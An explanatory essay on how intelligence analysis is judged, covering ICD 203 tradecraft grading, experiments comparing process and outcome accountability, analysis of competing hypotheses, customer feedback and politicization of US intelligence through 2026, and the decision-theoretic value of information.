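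Tradecraft standards have also become part of a political dispute. In August 2025 the director at the time, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the office that wrote *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast published every four years. According to an ODNI fact sheet, her team had reviewed a draft and found that it violated tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. ICD 203 prohibits promoting a political agenda but allows conclusions that conflict with the president's priorities. Readers would want graders who didn't work for the director to judge which of these the draft did.

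Some people want to change the standards themselves. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief criticizes the placement of relevance to the customer as only fifth of the nine, and argues that analysts who use AI tools should have to document the data and prompts behind their conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) instead recommends a bill that would write the existing directive, ICD 203, into law. A director could then no longer rewrite the standards alone, but could still weaken the grading by cutting the staff who do it.

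## Whether following good method makes forecasts more accurate

Writing ICD 203 into law would protect the standards, but it wouldn't show that they work. The case for grading tradecraft rests largely on the inference that sound method tends to produce accurate judgments, so a grade for method can substitute for a measure of accuracy when nobody can check a judgment against events.

Inferring a report's accuracy from its grade for method assumes that certain methods make analysts more accurate and that graders can recognize those methods in a finished report. Considering alternatives might well improve forecasts even if graders give the same credit to reports that merely list them. Graders might also agree perfectly on whether a report used a method that does nothing for accuracy.

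In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers called the agencies' reliance on their own theory of good judgment a "massive institutional bet". The agencies hold years of supervisors' ratings of how analysts work, and Tetlock and Mellers proposed using them to test the theory. If it is right, the analysts with the best ratings should go on to make the most accurate judgments. A weak correlation could mean that the rules are wrong, or that supervisors give high ratings to analysts they agree with.

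### Answering for method or for results

Process accountability means answering for how one reached a judgment, and outcome accountability means answering for whether it was right. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) treats ICD 203 as mainly process accountability and presents the arguments for each kind.

The main argument for process accountability is that analysts can't control luck. If they expect to be punished for bad luck, they may stick to the consensus or insist that a failed forecast was right except for its timing. People can also manipulate results. When the food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, the managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services they hadn't yet received. Analysts could improve their scores by forecasting more easy questions.

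Supporters of outcome accountability reply that analysts come to follow rules by rote and waste effort on looking rigorous. A supervisor who dislikes a dissenter's conclusion may also mark down her method, though a record of results could eventually vindicate her.

Most laboratory experiments have favored process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists better-calibrated probabilities and less continued investment in failing projects among its benefits. But the participants usually didn't know what their evaluators considered good procedure, so their safest course was to think carefully about every side of the question. An analyst with a published list of nine standards can take the easier course of satisfying the list.

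### How blame moves the warning threshold

Agencies already face a crude form of outcome accountability when critics blame them for individual failures. After the September 11 attacks, critics said the agencies had failed to connect related pieces of evidence. When the agencies' judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction proved wrong, critics said they had seen connections that weren't there. Tetlock and Mellers call this alternating blame "accountability ping-pong" and use signal detection theory to explain why it doesn't make analysts more accurate.

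In the theory, an agency's errors depend on how well it can tell real threats from harmless activity and on its threshold, which is how much evidence it requires before it warns. Some harmless activity looks threatening and some real threats look harmless, so no threshold can eliminate both false alarms and missed threats.

Suppose the agency in the attack-warning case can't give probabilities and must either warn or stay silent. The table shows the results of three different warning thresholds over the same 1,000 situations, 100 of which end in an attack. In the middle row, the agency warns whenever it would have said 40%.

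| Evidence the agency requires | Attacks it warns of | Attacks it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 43 | 57 | 15 |
| Strong | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| Weak | 94 | 6 | 306 |

An agency that has just taken the blame for a missed attack may move from the middle row to the bottom one. It will miss fewer attacks and look as if it has learned something, until critics notice the false alarms and push it back up the table. The usual measure of its ability to tell threats apart is

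d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of attacks the agency warns of, the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet situations in which it warns, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the middle row this is z(0.80) − z(0.133), or about 2. It is also about 2 in the other two rows, because the agency hasn't become any better at reading the evidence. A better agency could warn of 90 attacks with the same 120 false alarms.

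The threshold still matters to the government. If it reinforces the border at every warning, at 20 each time, and loses 100 in each missed attack, its total cost is 6,000 under the middle threshold, 6,860 under the stricter one and 8,600 under the looser one. In this case, punishing the agency for either kind of error would make the government worse off.

Tetlock and Mellers proposed that analysts state probabilities and be held accountable for their scores over many forecasts. The government could then choose its own threshold, and one unlucky forecast would hardly affect an analyst's record. Tetlock and Mellers admitted that nobody knew how much analysts could improve. Process accountability should be compared with this long-run form of outcome accountability, and they later helped to test the two against each other.

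### A ten-month experiment

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this in the fourth year of the IARPA tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes or an equal mix of the two, which they called hybrid accountability. From August 2014 to June 2015, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

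All three groups took the same 90-minute course in forecasting. It advised them to look up how often similar events had happened, update their forecasts as time passed, review their mistakes, and study what powerful people wanted and could do. Following this advice counted toward the score only in the process and hybrid groups.

A forecaster's process score had a maximum of 100 points. Half of those points were for behavior, mainly how often forecasters updated their forecasts, how many links they cited, how many news stories they opened and how many of their own explanations they considered especially useful. Chang and colleagues chose these measures because they had predicted accuracy in the tournament's first three years. They didn't tell forecasters exactly what they were counting, which made the score harder to manipulate.

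The other half came from ratings of the written explanations. About 11 trained forecasters from another part of the tournament rated each one on how useful it was to them and how insightfully the writer had applied the training. They couldn't see who had written it or what probability the writer had given, so they had less opportunity to reward writers for agreeing with them. This was a fairly serious attempt to grade method, with more graders per explanation than ODNI uses per report.

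The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast, and how often people who read its explanations then changed their own forecasts.

| What forecasters answered for | Mean Brier score (0 to 2) | Readings followed by a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Outcomes | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The Brier scores here add the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice as large as on the scale used earlier. The process group was significantly less accurate than the other two groups. For individual forecasters, though, the average gap between process and outcome accountability was only 0.018, and it wasn't significant on a second measure of accuracy. These two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the process group did worse on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that people held accountable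 for outcomes were freer to experiment and learn what worked.

In all three groups, the forecasters who reported using the guidelines more often were also more accurate. Yet the process group had the strongest incentive to use them and the worst scores. One explanation is that diligent, capable people tend both to follow guidelines and to forecast well, so pushing others to follow them has little effect on accuracy. If so, a process grade could help an agency identify its better forecasters without improving anyone's forecasts.

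Process accountability did help people share what they knew. The process group's explanations persuaded readers to change their forecasts more often. When readers changed their forecasts after reading an explanation, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. Some of the improvement may have come from news that readers would have taken into account anyway. The result still favors process accountability in intelligence, where the explanation is much of what the customer receives.

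Chang and colleagues also compared accountable forecasters with a group that had no accountability, which scored 0.41. This comparison is much weaker because they recruited that group separately, through press coverage of the tournament and with fewer entry requirements, instead of assigning people to it at random. They also gave it no training or feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the group's poor score, because another untrained group, which was accountable for outcomes, scored 0.27, about the same as the trained one. But the lack of feedback or the difference in recruits could explain it.

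The scores of that other untrained group cast some doubt on the first claim, that method raises accuracy. Results from earlier years of the tournament showed that training made forecasters more accurate, but this comparison showed no benefit. Averaging many people's forecasts removes some of their individual errors, so it may have hidden a benefit from training.

The experiment is strong evidence that holding forecasters accountable for outcomes works better than holding them accountable for process when they have more than 130 clear questions and regular feedback. Analysts often have neither. Where outcomes never arrive, an agency can only grade method or grade nothing. The only evidence here on that choice is the gap between 0.33 and 0.41, which comes from the badly matched comparison.

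### Structured techniques

Agencies also teach step-by-step procedures called structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, associated with the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. After removing evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

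Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object that counting only negative ratings discards useful evidence. In the attack-warning case, four items might fit an attack very well and one might count strongly against it, for ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. The same items might be weak evidence on whether the troops are on exercise, with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH would rank an exercise as more likely, because its negative ratings total −1 and the attack's total −2.

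The standard way to combine evidence is Bayes' theorem, which for two hypotheses A and B gives

odds of A against B = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if A / probability of the evidence if B)

This formula counts evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it. It also includes the prior odds, or how likely each hypothesis was to begin with, which ACH doesn't require analysts to consider.

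Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. A randomly chosen half took ACH training and used the technique, while the other half worked however they liked and took the training afterward. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. The two most likely tribes were the Conda and the Dengo. The man's traits were 2.25 times as probable for a Conda as for a Dengo, but there were three Dengos for every two Condas, so the odds that he was a Conda rather than a Dengo were 2.25 × 2/3, or 1.5 to 1. With all four tribes included, the correct probabilities were 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

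The table combines their results with those in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), which examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment.

| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
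| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Analysts who tested how sensitive their conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Analysts who chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group was much better at recognizing which evidence was useful, but its probabilities were no more accurate. Its average error was slightly larger, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A tradecraft grader would probably have preferred the ACH group's work, because it more often showed how the conclusion depended on particular pieces of evidence. These results are a reason to doubt that work with a more visible method is more accurate.

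Defenders of ACH could object that most of the analysts didn't follow it. Nineteen of the 25 counted evidence for each hypothesis as well as evidence against it, contrary to the instructions. The experiment is therefore a better test of training people in ACH than of the procedure itself, though an agency benefits from a technique only as its analysts actually use it. The task was also artificial, with precise numbers and no doubtful sources, and the analysts found it very hard. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had a smaller error (0.135) than either group. When Karvetski and Mandel later tested ACH on 227 people using evidence of varying reliability, it again didn't make their probabilities more coherent.

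Simple arithmetic did more for accuracy than ACH. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 1 reduced the average error for all 50 from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted probabilities across analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total improvement of 61%. Much of this improvement came from canceling random errors, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from analysts.

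The evidence on other techniques is mixed. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND pilot study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, summarizes several earlier experiments. In 2000 a study at a military intelligence college found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2005 Tetlock reported two experiments in which writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and a co-author replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen.

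Artner and colleagues then read real intelligence reports. Six of 29 CIA assessments explicitly used structured techniques, as did four of 14 National Intelligence Council products, though two of those four did so only in a box or an appendix. Eight of the 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers in a further sample also used them. The papers with structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes, and were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at arguing logically.

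But many of these papers used alternative scenarios, which almost by definition cover more than one outcome. Analysts also chose when to use a technique, so the better papers may have come from better analysts or offices with more time. Artner and colleagues didn't check whether the papers were accurate, and they presented the pilot as a demonstration of how to evaluate the techniques rather than as a conclusive evaluation of them.

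### When method can stand in for accuracy

Testing whether a method improves accuracy requires questions with known answers. Chang and colleagues had to wait for events to resolve their questions, and Mandel and colleagues invented a problem whose answer they could calculate. Evaluators therefore have to validate method grades on questions like these, then judge how far the results apply to questions that never resolve.

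An agency could grade reports on questions that will resolve within a year or two, before anyone knows the answers. If the reports with higher grades later have better Brier scores on questions of similar difficulty, the agency has a reason to trust its grades on similar questions that stay open. It should repeat the check once the grades affect people's careers, because analysts may then learn to produce what graders reward. Like any test of accuracy, the check would need many reports.

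It is much harder to know whether grades would still predict accuracy for judgments about a foreign leader's motives or the state of the world in twenty years. The agency could test whether grades predict accuracy as well for two-year forecasts as they do for two-month ones. If they predict accuracy less well at two years, there would be little reason to rely on them at twenty.

For now, tradecraft grades are probably better at identifying poorly supported judgments, such as one based on an unchecked informant, than at ranking reports with no obvious faults. If two reports both describe their sources honestly and consider alternatives, but one scores 20 out of 24 and the other 17, none of these experiments shows that the government should prefer the first report's probability.

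## Customer satisfaction and the pull toward politicization

When neither events nor tradecraft grades show which of two reports is better, an agency can still ask the people who read them. US agencies have tried this since the 1950s but have gotten few usable answers. Relying on the answers is also risky, because analysts who want good reviews may start telling officials what they want to hear.

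### How agencies find out what customers think

Many finished reports come with a feedback form. According to Riehle, the forms ask whether the report was useful and timely, whether it met the customer's requirements, and whether the customer used it to make a decision. Few readers fill them in, and those who do tend to be the most or least satisfied.

Suppose 100 officials read the report in the attack-warning case. Twenty are delighted, 60 think it adequate and 20 are annoyed. If half of the delighted and half of the annoyed return the form, but only 5% of the rest do, the agency gets 23 replies. Ten of those, or 43%, come from annoyed readers, who are only 20% of the audience. Delighted readers are just as overrepresented, so the average rating may be about right, but the agency will think its readers are far more divided than they are. If annoyed readers reply more often than delighted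 ones, the average will also be too low. Riehle thinks annoyed readers usually do reply more often, which means analysts hear more often that a report didn't matter than that it did.

Briefers can collect reactions from people who would never fill in a feedback form. The person who delivers the President's Daily Brief carries the customer's questions and comments back to the agencies. Julia Curlee, who once did this job, told a podcast by The Steady State that analysts would love to believe they can just send a paper to a waiting policymaker, but that somebody has to talk to the customer. The Defense Intelligence Agency also has an office that tracks whether Pentagon leaders read its analysis, ask follow-up questions or criticize it, but only senior people get this much attention.

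The agencies also run annual surveys. Senior defense intelligence officers interview decision-makers about how useful the past year's intelligence was. Officials can sometimes name a report that helped, but often no single report stands out. ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group, which grades tradecraft, separately asks customers across the government about objectivity, timeliness, accuracy, usefulness and sourcing.

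In its 2015 survey, customers were generally positive, though less consistently about sourcing. But only 15% of respondents had seen any product from the Office of Naval Intelligence. The other 85% may not have needed naval analysis, or may have tried it and given up. We can't tell which from satisfaction scores, because they come only from people who still read the reports.

It's also hard to find out how well the agencies act on feedback. A government-wide review that President Clinton ordered in 1993 recommended appointing a customer advocate for intelligence and continuously tracking what customers needed. When congressional auditors checked on progress, the CIA refused to give them the documents, and Riehle found no public record of what happened.

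By 1955, the CIA also kept a record that didn't depend on customers' opinions, a quarterly list of the NIEs that had contributed to National Security Council policy papers. The council was a good place to look for influence on policy, since *Intelligence Foundation for Policy*, an insider's account of 1953 to 1958, describes a formal system in which the president set policy and the departments then planned how to carry it out.

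One list includes a Special NIE from July 1958 on how other countries would react if the United States used nuclear weapons in a limited war in the Far East. The policy paper it supposedly informed is dated May 1958. Riehle infers that the CIA must have briefed the council while the estimate was still a draft, which is plausible. But a listing can't show whether the estimate shaped the policy or officials cited it because it agreed with what they had already decided. The lists also omit estimates that officials should have used but didn't.

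### The case for listening to customers

Customers know which decisions they face, when they have to make them and what they have already read, while analysts often have to guess. Even an accurate report can't help an official who never opens it. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the journalist Ben Caspit partly blamed a new database that made Israeli officials look up intelligence themselves instead of having it delivered. If he is right, asking officials what they had read might have exposed the problem, but grading the reports would not have.

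The outside reviews of 1996 made a similar case, based partly on customers' complaints. The Twentieth Century Fund's task force, as Davis summarizes it, found that officials outside the Defense Department too often considered intelligence analysis unreliable, unhelpful or irrelevant. The agencies were losing readers to the press, think tanks and officials' own staffs. Richard Haass, who directed another of the reviews, told senior CIA analysts that they had to work much more closely with policymakers to produce results rather than literature. Robert Gates thought analysts couldn't be relevant or timely unless they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers".

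The Brown Commission, which Congress set up, found that senior officials with a personal briefer or a liaison officer were generally satisfied, while many lower-ranking officials felt poorly served. It accepted that closeness to policymakers could distort analysis but thought the risk was manageable, because several experts review nearly every report and interagency boards review the national estimates. It agreed with Davis's testimony that an analyst in no danger of becoming politicized probably wasn't doing the job.

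These findings show that officials ignored a lot of analysis, but they're weaker evidence that closeness makes analysis better. An official may be happier with a personal briefer because he learns what she needs or because he learns what she likes. Senior officials also get the best service in general, so their briefers may not be the reason they were happier.

Customers also don't always know what to ask for. According to CIA's *Intelligence Community Policymaker Integration*, ODNI has produced orientation materials for new policy officials since 2009, including a briefing on how to use the intelligence agencies. Officials who are still learning what the agencies can do are not well placed to judge their performance.

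### How ratings could reward agreement

Critics of customer satisfaction as a standard argue that officials prefer analysis that supports policies they have already chosen. If officials' ratings affect analysts' careers or budgets, analysts will learn which conclusions officials like. They will then earn high ratings for agreeing with officials, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions.

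Some of the earliest evidence on what officials prefer comes from the political scientist Roger Hilsman. Later writers credit Hilsman (1952), in *Intelligence and Policy-making in Foreign Affairs*, with finding that officials most liked "backstopping", meaning facts that support a policy they have already adopted. Kent described Hilsman's interviews with scores of policymakers a little differently, writing that officials were extremely grateful for facts they needed before they could go further, and anything but grateful for estimates.

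That preference fits the argument, but it has a more innocent explanation, which is that officials need facts to choose a policy as well as to defend one. They may also have thought they could speculate as well as any analyst once they had the facts, and Kent admitted that a studious official could.

Kent had found that officials did not always praise estimates they agreed with, though they might still cite them as neutral opinions when arguing with colleagues. He thought estimates were most useful to non-specialists who had to take part in a decision, often including the president. An agency's ratings could therefore depend heavily on whether it asks the president or the official whose policy is under discussion.

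An agency could test whether officials' satisfaction ratings partly measure agreement. It could ask officials for their views before they read a report, and have graders who don't know those views score the report's tradecraft. If officials gave higher ratings to reports that matched their views than to equally well-made reports that didn't, agreement would be affecting the ratings.

Analysts probably learn little from ratings on feedback forms, because customers return so few of them. They can learn much more from seeing which reports reach the president, who gets promoted and who loses a job.

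If they do learn, the harm can be large. Suppose the defense minister in the attack-warning case has promised voters there will be no mobilization. He gives every reassuring 2.5% report 4 points out of 5 and every alarming 40% report 2 points. After 90 days he revises his scores for reports that were followed by an attack, raising warnings to 5 and cutting reassurances to 1. The government reinforces the border after every warning, and its costs are the same as before. The agency can report honestly, replace half of its warnings, chosen at random, with reassurances, or always reassure him.

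| What the agency does | Average rating on delivery | Average rating after 90 days | Cost to the government over 1,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 3.60 | 3.78 | 6,000 |
| Replaces half its warnings | 3.80 | 3.74 | 8,000 |
| Always reassures | 4.00 | 3.70 | 10,000 |

If the agency collects ratings on delivery, its ratings are higher the more it costs the government. Collecting them 90 days later puts the honest agency slightly ahead, but only because the minister gives it credit for warnings that proved right. Officials may not give that credit. Riehle quotes Thomas Fingar's remark that Washington recognizes only two possibilities, "policy success and intelligence failure". If the minister takes the credit for having prepared and leaves his ratings of those warnings at 2, the honest agency's average drops to 3.54, while the agency that always reassures him stays at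 3.70.

The ratings in this example are invented, and a different minister would give different ones. A minister who feared a surprise attack more than an unpopular mobilization might instead reward analysts for warning too often.

### What counts as politicization

The agency that always reassures the minister is politicizing its analysis by almost any definition, but definitions differ on less clear cases. The Council on Foreign Relations' 1996 task force, which Davis quotes, described politicization as distorting information or judgment "in order to please political authorities". The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines it as manipulating intelligence so that it reflects policy preferences. Gates, speaking to analysts as CIA director in 1992, defined it more broadly to include deliberate distortion in favor of any preferred line of thinking, including a manager's own.

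In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (January 2003), Davis says politicization includes cases where analysts deliberately distort their work to support or oppose a policy. He also includes conspicuously bad tradecraft that produces the same kind of distortion, even if nobody intended it. Pherson and Pherson cite Richard Betts's observation that politicization can start at the top or lower down.

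An analyst who slants a report because she hates the president's policy is politicizing it by Davis's definition, but not by the task force's, since she isn't trying to please anyone in power. A manager who forces a pet theory on his staff, with no policy at stake, fits Gates's definition but not Rovner's. Under all of these definitions, agreeing with officials doesn't by itself make a report politicized, because the evidence may support their policy. A customer who approves of the report won't necessarily know whether it does.

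Analysis can become politicized without anyone ordering it. Kent described a writer who reasons from the facts toward a conclusion, sees where the argument is going and doesn't like it. The conclusion might make him look soft on Communism, embarrass a superior or hurt his agency's budget. So he drops one fact, gives another more weight and reaches a safer conclusion. Kent hoped intelligence professionals did this less often than policy officials who wrote their own estimates. Tradecraft graders could easily miss this distortion because the finished report may have good sources and a tidy argument.

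Analysts can also avoid a subject altogether, which leaves customers with no report to complain about. John Gentry, a former CIA analyst quoted in The Intercept (2024), says analysis under President Obama suffered from "politicization by omission", in which analysts left out issues because the results might displease their superiors.

### How often analysts report distortion

ODNI has surveyed analysts about objectivity every year since 2006. In the 2015 survey, 40% of respondents at Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, said someone had tried to distort or suppress their analysis despite persuasive evidence. The average was 13%, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. Mideast intelligence analysts fear*.

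In 2022, 18% of respondents across the agencies told ODNI they had experienced distortion or suppression in violation of ICD 203 during the past year. The question had changed, so the two averages don't show that the problem grew. The respondents may also be unrepresentative. At the Office of Naval Intelligence, 125 people answered out of what appears to be a staff of 1,007, and people with a grievance may have been more eager than others to take part, or more afraid to.

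Much of the distortion probably had little to do with pleasing customers. Of those who rated their experience with the President's Daily Brief, 36% called its adherence to the standards mixed or unsatisfactory. When ODNI asked this group for the main reason, 24% chose pressure to reach consensus and 15% chose efforts to distort or suppress analysis because of who would read it. That 15% is about 5% of everyone who rated the brief, which is still troubling for a document that goes to the president. More respondents may have seen such efforts, since each could give only one main reason.

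The reasons people give for changing a report can also be hard to interpret. One option in ODNI's questionnaire is that someone changed or deleted content "to better meet customer needs". An editor could give that reason for cutting an irrelevant paragraph or for removing an unwelcome conclusion.

### Dismissals since 2025

In spring 2025, the National Intelligence Council assessed that Venezuela's government probably wasn't directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The White House had said the opposite to justify deporting people it accused of belonging to the gang. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the politicization of the intelligence agencies. At least two people dismissed during her staff cuts had been involved in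 the Venezuela assessment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*.

In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had concluded in an early assessment that American strikes in June had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while President Trump said the strikes had obliterated its nuclear sites. The Pentagon gave no detailed public reason for the removal, though press reports cited a loss of confidence in Kruse.

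Gabbard also revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials that month. One of them says in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* that the news came from a friend who had seen her announcement on X. In the announcement, she accused the group of politicizing intelligence, mishandling information and violating tradecraft standards, which the writer says she didn't specify.

The administration was accusing its predecessors of the same offense. In July 2025 it declassified a CIA review of the assessment of Russia's role in the 2016 election. The CIA's director said agency heads at the time had created a politically charged environment that led to an unusual analytic process. The assessment's main author, now retired, denies that anyone interfered with the findings on Russia and calls the move political, according to Wiggins (2025).

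The timing of the dismissals is suspicious, but it doesn't prove why they happened. Gabbard cut about 40% of her office's staff, and many of those people presumably had no part in a disputed assessment. To support its general charge of politicization, the government would have to show which evidence the Venezuela analysts distorted or ignored.

Whatever the motive, analysts who believe that colleagues lost their jobs over an unwelcome conclusion may avoid writing one themselves. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that the firings and revocations are teaching analysts that only silence is safe. Curlee, who lost a CIA job in 2025, isn't a neutral witness. Curlee told PBS that the dismissal was due to personal identity rather than any analysis, but that the government had targeted others for what they said.

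There is some evidence of such an effect. The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity surveys the agency's staff each year, and in July 2026 The Atlantic reported that the number who worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump's return (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*). The Atlantic's sources were anonymous, the survey was voluntary, and it isn't clear how many people answered.

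Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, says a separate survey of intelligence staff showed that in 2025 they began to "feel very real political pressure". He also says there is evidence that analysts hesitate to write about controversial topics. Himes will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027 and plans to investigate. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change, but nobody outside the government can tell how large it was without the full results.

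Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator whose qualifications worried lawmakers of both parties, ran ODNI for about two months until Jay Clayton took over in August, according to ABC News' *Trump's housing regulator Bill Pulte says he'll hand over intel reins* (2026). Tensions between ODNI and the CIA have eased since Gabbard left, but officials told Banco and Landay that some of the resulting problems persist.

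Congress is also a customer. It briefly stopped receiving reports from Gabbard's office after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Whatever the reason, officials who decide who receives a report also decide whose satisfaction an agency can measure, and they may have political reasons to limit the audience. Years earlier, a senior official complained to Davis's colleagues that any assessment finding fault with an administration initiative amounted to policymaking, because it gave Congress ammunition.

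### Telling a challenge from pressure

Officials often have good reasons to challenge analysts. Davis's 2003 paper came out during a dispute over Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda, but he saw similar tension in arguments over Vietnam in the 1960s and Soviet intentions in the 1970s. Some of this tension reflects different attitudes to odds. Davis says that when analysts call something unlikely, they usually mean odds of about three to one against, and they are ready to move on. An official may think a one-in-four chance deserves more work. In the attack-warning case, the official would be right, because reinforcing is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 20%.

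Davis thinks officials are entitled to change the question, demand a closer look at the evidence and ask for further reports, even when they hope the results will support views they already hold. Requests for such backstopping are legitimate, provided analysts answer them honestly. He also warns analysts not to allege politicization whenever a manager tightens the standards for a sensitive report.

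The table applies his distinction to the attack-warning case.

| Legitimate challenge | Pressure |
|---|---|
| "What would we expect to see if the troops were on exercise?" | "Write that the troops are on exercise." |
| The minister asks for equally good evidence whether a report is alarming or reassuring | The minister demands near-certainty for a warning but accepts any plausible reassurance |
| He asks for the best case against the warning, labeled as an alternative | He asks the analysts to remove their own judgment |
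| He hears their answer, disagrees and makes his own decision | He threatens their jobs unless the answer changes |

Officials apply a double standard of proof when they ask for little evidence that a policy is right and a great deal that it is wrong. William Casey, who led the CIA in the 1980s, told analysts that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" when they doubted how far the Soviet Union supported terrorism. Another official dismissed evidence against an administration initiative by telling an analyst that it wouldn't win a murder conviction. Either comment could be fair, so a double standard can be hard to spot in a single conversation.

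Even reasonable challenges can distort analysis if officials make them only when they dislike the conclusion. Suppose the minister sends every 40% warning back for review, up to three times, but never questions a reassurance. At each review, the analysts have a 20% chance of dropping the warning for no good reason. About 51% of the warnings (0.8³) survive all three reviews, so nearly half disappear, as they did when the agency deliberately replaced half of them, although nobody has lied or made a threat. Reviews that caught real mistakes could improve the warnings instead. An agency can reduce the risk by reviewing some reassuring reports just as rigorously.

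Davis advises analysts to fix every genuine fault in their tradecraft, so that any remaining complaint is more likely to be political. If their judgment still holds after the extra work, they should stand by it. This test is useful, but an official can always find one more fault. Davis also points out that analysts have no other market for their work, so they may find it hard to keep refusing to change a judgment even when nobody has threatened them.

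Analysts can take a dispute to an ombudsman, who can compare successive drafts and check whether the evidence changed when the conclusion did. In one such inquiry, ODNI's ombudsman found that the agencies had mostly been responding to and resisting outside pressure, but also documented a few deliberate acts that politicized intelligence. In the 2022 survey, about two-thirds of those who had experienced distortion said they sought help, but 41% of respondents didn't know what the ombudsman for all the intelligence agencies did.

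Analysts also need to believe that they won't lose their jobs for complaining. Zulauf recalls in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, promised not to retaliate against anyone who told her something she didn't want to hear. Her promise couldn't bind her successors.

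## Decision value: what a report is worth to the person who must act

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better an official can expect to do with a report than without it. They ignore how he feels about the report, because he can resent one that saves his country a fortune and enjoy one that changes nothing.

### Calculating the value of information

The theory comes mainly from the statistician David Blackwell and Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for everyone who might use it. Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) showed how to calculate what information is worth for a particular decision. Howard argued that how much an uncertainty matters depends on what is at stake as well as on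 the probabilities.

If we count everything as a loss, including the cost of precautions, the formula is

value of information = L₀ − Σ P(r) × L(r)

where L₀ is the expected loss from the best choice without a report, P(r) is the chance of receiving report r, and L(r) is the expected loss from the best choice after receiving it.

In the attack-warning case, a government with no report sits still and expects to lose 10. With the agency's reports, it reinforces at 40%, which costs 20, and sits still at 2.5%, for an expected loss of 2.5. The reports come in a ratio of one to four, so

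value = 10 − (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2.5) = 10 − 6 = 4

The government should be willing to pay up to 4 for each report. With perfect foresight, it would reinforce only before real attacks, and its expected loss would fall to 2. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 8, which is the most that any analysis of this question can be worth.

All of the 4 comes from the warnings. A 2.5% report may comfort the defense minister, but the government would have sat still anyway.

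The government should reinforce whenever the probability of attack is above

threshold = cost of acting / loss that acting prevents

which here is 20/100, or 20%. If reinforcing cost 50, the threshold would be 50% and the government would sit still even after a warning. If it cost only 1, the threshold would be 1% and the government would reinforce even after a reassurance. In both cases the same reports would be worth nothing, because neither report would change the choice. They are worth most when reinforcing costs 10. The threshold then equals the overall attack rate, so a government without reports has no reason to prefer either choice, and each report is worth 6.

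A report's value also depends on what else the customer will learn. In Howard's example, a company bidding for a contract doesn't know its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Under his assumptions, learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, and learning both is worth slightly more than the sum of the two values.

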